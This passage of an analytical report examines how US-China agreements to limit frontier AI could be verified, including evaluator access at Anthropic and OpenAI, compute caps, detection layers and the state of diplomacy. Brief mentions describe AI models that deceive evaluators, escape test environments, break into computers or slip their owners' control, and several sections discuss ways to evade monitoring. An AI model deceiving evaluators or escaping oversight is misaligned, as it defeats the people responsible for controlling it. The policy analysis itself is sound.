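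Early research is small in scale, so a ban on it would be hard to reconcile with academic freedom. Baker and colleagues would protect ordinary researchers by verifying only projects that use thousands of chips. A research ban with that limit would miss many of the experiments it was meant to stop, but without the limit it would apply to university laboratories.

Scher's main answer is to have software read code and research plans, report only possible violations and send a case to a human only when necessary. There are also precedents for reviewing research. Universities already require approval for experiments on people, and US law makes nuclear weapon designs secret by default and lets the government block the publication of some patent applications.

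With automation, fewer officials would read a researcher's files, but the government would still decide which ideas were forbidden. The university precedent is also imperfect, because ethics committees mainly consider risks to participants. A reviewer of AI research would have to predict what others might do with the results, which Scher concedes is difficult. Scher considers whistleblower programmes minimally invasive and unlikely to be misused, which is a reason to set them up before more intrusive methods.

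### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Two American AI companies have begun to admit outsiders, though no treaty requires it. In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, promised to give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees. Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

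In October Anthropic gave this access to METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees received company computers, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or details of the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can remove narrowly defined information, and METR can publicly question those removals. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues working on the same risks.

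Other evaluators have less access or are less independent of the company. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical and biological risks, needs permission to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. But Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture for its evaluation and already runs a joint business group with the firm, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has published an open letter opposing such commercial ties.

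OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's promise of "deep access" to material such as checkpoints, source code and training data. The terms give less access than an employee has. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They can suggest staff to speak to, but may speak only to those OpenAI selects. They cannot publish what they learn from these conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

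In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's promise. The evaluators cannot read OpenAI's internal chat, and none of them will check whether the company follows its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers also see the terms as a retreat. OpenAI had recently dismissed them, ostensibly for improperly sharing information during an outside safety project, and Mowshowitz thinks the dismissals could discourage other staff from speaking to evaluators.

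### Why a rival state would learn less from them

METR's work at Anthropic shows how much insiders can find. In a separate review that ended in October, METR compared Anthropic's public risk report with a private version and other internal data. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR found the public report understated how much the company's AI development had accelerated. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for its conclusions. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR acknowledged that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgment more than is ideal.

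The Chinese government would have less reason than the American public to do so. METR is funded by donations and has a policy on conflicts of interest, but it belongs to a consortium run by the US standards institute NIST, works with Britain's AI Security Institute and advises the European AI Office. These ties do not show bias, but China had no part in choosing METR and cannot decide what METR examines or see what Anthropic removed.

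An evaluator inside a company also cannot check what happens elsewhere. METR could find that Anthropic was complying with a rule without knowing that a US government laboratory was breaking it. The companies' promises of access are voluntary, so the companies could withdraw it when a rival state most wanted it, such as during a crisis.

China has no equivalent that would reassure Americans. Poe Zhao, a China technology analyst, told The Indian Express that Chinese regulators can inspect the training data and algorithms behind public AI services, but that China's rules do not give an independent evaluator ongoing access during development. Zhao also noted that Amodei combined the proposal for evaluators with measures to preserve the American lead, including blocking chip sales to China. Beijing is therefore likely to consider how the proposal would affect competition as well as safety.

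Embedded evaluators would be useful to a rival only if an agreement gave the Verifier a say in choosing them and guaranteed their access. The agreement could also let the Verifier test the withheld evidence in a trusted cluster. METR's proposal that developers allow private staff interviews would bring the arrangement closer to the one Baker and colleagues describe. The current programmes at least give companies practice in working with outsiders and arguing over what to keep secret.

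### When AI does more of the research

All these methods become weaker if AI systems replace the people who might talk. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed around 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI but called that figure very uncertain. Because the tasks are easy to score, progress on them may exaggerate the real improvement.

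Anthropic's staff gave a much higher figure, estimating in informal polls that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average. Infobae reports that METR considered this very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and faster individuals do not make a whole company equally fast. METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its sample size and the framing of its questions.

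People still direct the work. According to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express, most of the acceleration comes from researchers using AI as an assistant, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028.

A company that works faster may keep all its staff and do more, so these figures do not show how many people a secret project could do without. But in the model above, with p at 0.1 percent, a project of Gemini's size has a 71 percent chance of producing a report. If AI let a state do the same work with half the people, the chance would fall to 47 percent, and with a twelfth of them, to 10 percent.

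Baker and colleagues expect that even if AI did all the research, projects might still need leaders, people to build and maintain data centres, and perhaps people to oversee the AI. They also suggest requiring developers to train AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A state could undo that training, but the people it needed to do so could report it.

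Scher warns that a state can easily copy AI systems that do research, and that these are much harder to find than human researchers, especially if they run on ordinary computers. Once they are good enough, a secret project would need only chips, which makes finding hidden data centres even more important. But Scher also argues that monitoring everything an AI system writes raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring a person.

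An agreement could also try to keep AI systems from becoming capable researchers. Scher's example would limit computer code to 5 percent of a model's training data and require the model to score below a threshold on tests of research ability. Nobody can yet establish the upper limit of what a model can do, so a low score would be weak evidence that the model lacks that ability. Anthropic's researchers already rely on AI in their daily work, so the rule would come too late for the models they use.

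## Proposed agreements and how far each could be verified

Proposed AI agreements range from telling a rival about large training runs to halting most frontier development for decades. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals that describe their enforcement or verification measures in detail. A Verifier of any agreement would need to establish some version of the same four claims: that the Prover described its work truthfully, that the work met the rule, that the known chips did no other large-scale work, and that no large group of chips is hidden. Which claim is hardest to establish depends on what the agreement demands.

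### Notice of large training runs

The least demanding agreement would require states to report to each other every training run above a threshold such as 10²⁶ FLOP. Any reported run would be allowed, so the Verifier would not have to judge the model. A Prover could break the rule only by omitting a run or understating its size, so the Verifier would concentrate on finding hidden chips and unreported work on known chips.

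Inspectors could count chips, look for tampering and install cameras almost immediately with current technology, according to MIRI's summary of *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, first published November 2024). Power meters could help to tell training from inference, though researchers have tried this only in laboratories and simulations. The main gap in verification is the chips already sold, many of which have no known owner.

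That gap matters less here than under stricter rules, because a state gains little by hiding a run it could have reported and carried out legally. In the earlier example based on Coe and Vaynman's model, the monitor had to detect about 17 percent of attempts when successful cheating was worth 60. If successful cheating is worth 30 or less, the deal holds without any monitoring, because the risk that success will expose the cheater is enough to deter cheating.

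Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a much stricter agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, but they would begin with transparency and confidence-building measures. They point out that past arms control agreements developed in stages.

### Required tests before deployment

A stricter agreement could require every large model to pass a test before anyone uses it. The Verifier would then also need to know that the tested model is the one the Prover trained, that the test detects the danger, and that no untested model is in use.

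Scher and Thiergart propose running the test in a protected area of a computer, using only code that both sides have approved. The software would confirm that the model's code and weights match those used in training or deployment, so the Prover could not submit a weaker model. MIRI expects minimal versions of this soon, but doubts that current chips could withstand attacks by a state. Google's test with OpenMined shows that the method works between partners. Rivals would need something closer to the neutral data centre that Harack and colleagues describe, which nobody has built.

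Better hardware would not improve the tests themselves. MIRI judges that, as of 2026, AI systems are gaining abilities faster than evaluators can learn to measure them. An agreement could instead require a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a particular use of a model is safe. Airlines and medical device makers already have to produce safety cases. A safety case can cover dangers that a fixed test leaves out, but rival governments may find it harder to agree on whether an argument is convincing than on whether a score is above a threshold.

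Secret use is the other weak point, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. A Prover that skipped the test could let a small military staff use the model on a few dozen chips, and methods designed to find thousands of chips would probably miss so few. MIRI thinks monitoring every copy of a model may be possible if its weights stay in a few data centres secure against theft. The Verifier would have a better chance of catching an untested model if the agreement required the test as soon as training ended, since training uses thousands of chips.

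Such an agreement could build on China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0. The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's* reports that the framework asks developers to check safety during training. The risks it lists include models that deceive evaluators, escape from test environments or improve themselves. The framework is guidance that developers have no legal duty to follow.

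### A cap on training compute

A compute cap would bar states from training any model with more than an agreed amount of computation. *When the world's at stake*, in War on the Rocks, calls this the most straightforward of the verifiable limits to monitor, because data centres and their power supplies are visible and an agreement could require the data centres to produce logs.

The Verifier needs all four claims here, and the third is much harder to verify than under a notice rule. A Prover that owns a million chips will say that most of them are serving customers, and the Verifier must confirm that those chips are not being used for training. Scher and Thiergart suggest combining logs, re-execution and measurements of power use and network traffic. If inspectors could temporarily sample a data centre's work, they could learn which patterns of power use and traffic are harmless, which would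 make outside measurements more informative.

A data centre could also use chips that cannot train models. Companies such as Groq already sell chips specialised for inference, but MIRI warns that a determined state might still be able to train models on them. Manufacturers would have to design the chips specifically to prevent training.

None of these methods is ready to verify a cap at the largest data centres, where even a small accounting error could hide a forbidden run.

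A cap also needs a way to end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reviews earlier treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons and the environment, and finds none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. Those treaties mostly cover withdrawal by a state before the treaty has achieved its purpose.

Finke compares several conditions for raising the cap. A fixed date is easy to verify, but the risk may be just as high on that date, and developers who expect the cap to lapse can prepare in the meantime. A council of AI safety experts could judge the risk directly, but governments may disagree with its judgment and resent the loss of control. Finke recommends a fixed period, after which an organisation set up at the start would specify the conditions for safe development. The methods for checking compliance might be of little use for checking those conditions,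 because measurements in a data centre do not show whether researchers have made AI safe.

States could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. Finke bases this on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement suddenly acquires enough chips to match the signatories. The fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months, so the signatories could respond before that country was ready.

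Four months' notice gives less protection against a signatory that already has the chips. A million chips like the H100, running at 40 percent of capacity, can perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about three days. The notice period therefore helps only if the cap and the inspections remain in force until it ends.

### A halt

The 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues would stop AI systems from becoming more capable in general while letting people keep using existing ones. They believe that superintelligence, meaning AI much better than humans at every mental task, could kill everyone if developers build it before they know how to control it. The draft divides new training runs by size:

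- above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is banned
- between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers need approval, monitoring and methods that inspectors accept
- below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train without permission.

The ban would cover new models considerably smaller than current ones. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the limit. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be in a monitored facility. Inspectors would have continuous physical access at first, because monitoring built into the chips is not yet reliable. The agreement might last for decades, and the United States and China would lead the council in charge of it.

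The 16-chip limit protects the ban much better than it protects the approval rule. Sixteen H100s at 40 percent of capacity would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, but only 18 days to reach 10²². An owner could therefore legally keep enough unmonitored chips to do a run that requires approval.

The ban proposed by Scher and colleagues starts at 10²⁴ FLOP, far below frontier models. About 290 H100s at 40 percent of capacity could perform that much computation in 100 days. Scher and colleagues argue that verification is practical because frontier development needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, but computation near the threshold needs far fewer. Baker and colleagues designed their six layers for thousands of chips working for months, so their confidence does not apply to this threshold either. Rahman estimates that even a private company could afford to evade the ban.

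The draft tries to close this gap by using records, intelligence and inspections to find the chips already sold. Scher and colleagues argue that old chips will still matter even if they soon become a small share of the total, because a hundred thousand missing H100s can do the same amount of forbidden training however many newer chips exist.

The draft also bans research that would lead to superintelligence or weaken verification. Inspectors would have to check compliance with this ban mainly through people. The draft lets states keep their chips so that existing AI services can keep running. This is a large risk, because a state that left the agreement could quickly train a forbidden model. If states destroyed their chips and chip factories, rebuilding might take a decade or more, but they would also lose those services.

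| Agreement | Hardest thing to establish | Could start soon | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of large runs | No large run is missing from the declarations | Inspections, chip counts, whistleblower offices | An inventory of chips already sold |
| Tests before deployment | The test detects the danger, and nobody uses an untested model | Tests between parties that trust the host | A neutral test site and better tests |
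| Cap on training | Chips declared as serving customers did no training | Logs and inspections of large sites | Accurate accounting for millions of chips |
| Halt | No small group of chips is training, and nobody is doing banned research | Continuous inspection of large sites | A way to find small groups of chips |

### How the six layers combine

No single method fills the gaps in the last column, which is why Baker and colleagues propose six layers: security features in chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. If three independent layers each detect half of all violations, the chance that at least one detects a given violation is

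1 − 0.5³ = 87.5 percent

With six such layers, it is 98.4 percent.

Shared weaknesses reduce these figures. Network taps and chip certificates may both depend on the same trusted cluster to check their data, and whistleblower programmes and interviews both fail if the state has frightened its staff. If there is a 20 percent chance that the Prover has found a weakness that defeats every layer, three layers detect 70 percent of violations and six detect 79 percent. More layers cannot raise detection above 80 percent, so removing the shared weakness would improve detection more than adding a seventh layer.

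The layers also cover different violations. Chip features, taps and sensors mainly show what declared chips are doing. The Verifier has to rely on staff, intelligence and chip tracking to find a hidden data centre. A count of six layers therefore overstates the protection against hidden data centres, which are already the hardest violation to detect. Each extra layer may also expose more of the Prover's secrets, the trade-off that worries Daley.

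*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) groups the methods differently, into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, and calls them complementary. Inspections and interviews would presumably count as oversight, re-execution and zero-knowledge proofs as proof, and chip features and network taps as infrastructure. An agreement could begin with oversight, which needs the least new technology, and add the others as they mature. The paper, written jointly by Chinese and Western researchers and published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November, also examines how to turn broad goals into specific claims that someone can check.

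### What an alarm means

Detection rates alone do not tell the Verifier how to interpret an alarm. Suppose that 5 percent of states are violating the agreement in a given year, that the Verifier detects 90 percent of violations, and that it wrongly raises an alarm about 5 percent of compliant states. Among 1,000 such cases:

- 50 are violations, and 45 of them set off an alarm
- 950 are compliant, and about 47 of them set off an alarm anyway.

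Of the 92 or so alarms, 45 are real, so an alarm means a violation about half the time. If there is no alarm, the chance of a violation falls from 5 percent to about half a percent.

A second, independent check with the same error rates would settle most cases. If it also raised an alarm, the chance of a violation would rise to about 94 percent. Repeating the first check would add much less evidence if the same harmless fault set it off again.

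Combining layers catches more violations but also causes more false alarms. The table assumes three independent layers, each of which detects half of violations and wrongly flags 5 percent of compliant states. It also assumes, as before, that 5 percent of states are in violation.

| Layers that must agree | Violations detected | Compliant states flagged | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
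| Any one | 87.5% | 14.3% | 24% |
| At least two | 50% | 0.7% | 78% |
| All three | 12.5% | 0.01% | 98% |

A Verifier that waited for all three layers to agree would almost never accuse an innocent state, but it would miss seven violations out of eight. One that imposed penalties whenever any layer raised an alarm would be wrong three times out of four. The sensible response is to let weak evidence trigger a mild response and require more evidence for a stronger one. Several proposals supply steps for this:

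1. The Verifier asks the Prover to explain the finding, which may come from a broken sensor or a software update.
2. It re-runs the suspicious work, as Choi and colleagues suggest for unusual segments of a training run.
3. If the result is unclear or the Prover disputes it, a human auditor examines files that the Prover has agreed to show, as Harack and colleagues propose.
4. Inspectors ask to enter a suspected site. Scher and colleagues include such challenge inspections in their draft.
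5. If the evidence of a violation is strong, other states use diplomatic pressure and then economic sanctions.
6. As a last resort, Scher and colleagues would let states disrupt the violator's AI development by other means.

Finke mentions designs in which signatories hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure and can shut it down by withholding the keys. This would give states a response stronger than sanctions but short of force. But if the keys stopped working automatically at the first alarm, about half the shutdowns in the example above would affect a compliant state.

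The early steps also have to be quick, because a large data centre could finish a forbidden run while diplomats were still exchanging letters. The agreement could therefore require the Prover to pause any disputed work until the Verifier has re-run part of it.

### Better algorithms and smaller runs

A common objection to limits set in FLOP is that they weaken as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues accept an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run of 10²² FLOP, which would need no approval under their draft, could match one of 10²⁴ FLOP after a little over four years. To keep the same protection, the 16-chip limit would have to fall to a single H100 after two and a half years.

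This also complicates Finke's plan to raise a cap in stages once conditions are met. Developers can build more capable models each year even under a fixed cap, so the limit on capabilities would partly loosen before anyone approved a higher cap. Finke acknowledges that a cap on computation would slow AI development without pausing it.

Scher and colleagues respond by restricting research. If a ban cut both research effort and the rate of progress to 10 percent, the upper end of Scher's guess, a hundredfold improvement would take about 42 years instead of four. But progress can come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, according to a study that Scher and colleagues cite. Another invention of that size would shorten the 42 years by about 18. The restriction is also the hardest part of the draft to verify, because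 researchers can develop many new methods with only a few chips.

Small runs might also become dangerous in themselves. Much recent progress has come from letting models compute for longer when they answer, which a limit on training does not cover. Scher and colleagues concede that their draft depends on AI development still needing large amounts of computation, and that the draft may no longer be enough if governments wait. They doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and consider it morally wrong to try.

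They propose halting before anyone trains a dangerous model. Once one exists, the agreement would have to control who runs it, which takes more intrusive checks. They also want the halt to come before AI systems can automate AI research, because faster research could make up for restrictions on chips. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest there may be little time left to halt before then.

Baker and colleagues would use the time that verification gains to prepare defences. Scher and colleagues think defences will not be enough, since some attacks, perhaps with biological weapons, may take far fewer resources to carry out than to stop. A limit that weakens over ten years is still useful if Baker's group is right. But if defences will not be enough, the agreement has to last until researchers have solved the underlying safety problem, and every improvement in algorithms shortens the time it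 can last.

### Why either rival would join

The leading state has a reason to refuse a limit, because accepting one would mean giving up an advantage. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. On 20 November 2026, President Trump said the United States was first and China second, and added "Whoever wins SI wins". SI stands for "super intelligence", his preferred term for AI. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports that he also said the two countries could work together on safeguards.

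Scher and colleagues reply that superintelligence would threaten everyone, whoever built it, and that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction should persuade any government. This argument can persuade only leaders who believe the estimate, and Scher and colleagues admit that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt.

Leaders who are less alarmed might also favor a mutual slowdown. A state that is seven months ahead can spend at most seven months on extra safety work before its rival catches up. If both slow down, the leading state can take longer and keep its position. Amodo argues in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that verification would let both countries slow down without naively trusting each other. Amodo develops verification technology, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion.

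This version of the deal is least attractive to the follower because it preserves the leader's advantage. When Anthropic's Dario Amodei called in September for a "worldwide pacing of the frontier" that would include China, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson accused American AI executives of spreading "threat narratives". The Insider's *Китай обвинил ИИ-компании США в разжигании конфронтации*, drawing on the Washington Post, reports that Trump also rejected a slowdown. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, said in The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026) that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies.

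Chinese scientists have made similar objections. At a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December, Gao Wen, a member of China's strategic advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount". *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) adds that Gao wanted regulation to make AI systems trustworthy without holding the technology back. His position is more compatible with required tests than with a cap.

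Earlier treaties attracted members by offering them benefits. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) points out that the IAEA helps its members use nuclear energy peacefully, and that the chemical weapons agency does the same for chemistry. An AI agreement could similarly share safe applications. American policy, however, has been moving toward sharing less. On 16 November the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected.

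### Who would control the verification system

A system for tracking chips, monitoring training and questioning researchers would give its operators considerable power. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse it, and suggest narrow legal powers, control by several countries and public reporting as safeguards. They also argue that without an agreement, between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence, which would concentrate power far more.

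The comparison is persuasive only if superintelligence is likely to arrive and to obey its owners. Someone who doubts either will compare the surveillance with today's situation and see mostly drawbacks. The draft's council also raises the problem, because the United States and China would start as its only members. They could inspect each other, but countries without advanced AI would live under rules they had little power to change. Scher and colleagues defend the small council, arguing that fewer members can change the rules faster, which matters when algorithms are improving.

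*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* mentions a looser model, the Financial Action Task Force, whose member states adopt common rules against money laundering and review each other's compliance. A similar arrangement for AI would spread power more widely and not require a formal treaty. But peer review depends on members giving reviewers honest information, so rivals would still need technical checks for anything they wanted to hide from each other.

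### The US-China dialogue by December 2026

The United States and China have so far agreed to less than any of these proposals would require. Their AI talks grew out of a summit in Beijing in May 2026, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts on the September agreement. The texts match closely, except that China's uses "AI" where the American one uses "super intelligence".

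According to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's prepared remarks of 10 November, the two sides would exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and warn each other of serious incidents. ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue contains no commitment to slow AI development. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither side had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

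Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that for the channel to work, both governments would first have to require their AI companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on when to notify each other (*US, China plan AI incident channel*). He suggested that an AI agent breaking into computers in either country could be one trigger for notification. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the September results might be close to the most that current relations allow.

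At the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi Jinping called for closer coordination on AI safety and for AI to remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day, Bessent announced the unwritten understanding on military decisions. He said competition would not affect it and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. The presidents were expected to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

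Trump's position on AI regulation is unclear. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report in which he said that he and Xi both wanted AI regulations. But VOA reported that in Shenzhen he said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

Most public assessments of whether verification is ready come from researchers. Shih and colleagues conclude that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need further research, testing and discussion with governments and industry. They also consider how the two countries could develop verification technology that both would trust.

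Amodo reports that on 28 July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Companies, nonprofits and government safety institutes have run practical trials, such as OpenMined's tests with Anthropic and Google. The named participants in those two tests were from the United States, Britain and Singapore, so the trials have not yet shown whether an American and a Chinese organisation could agree on the code, the hardware and the host.
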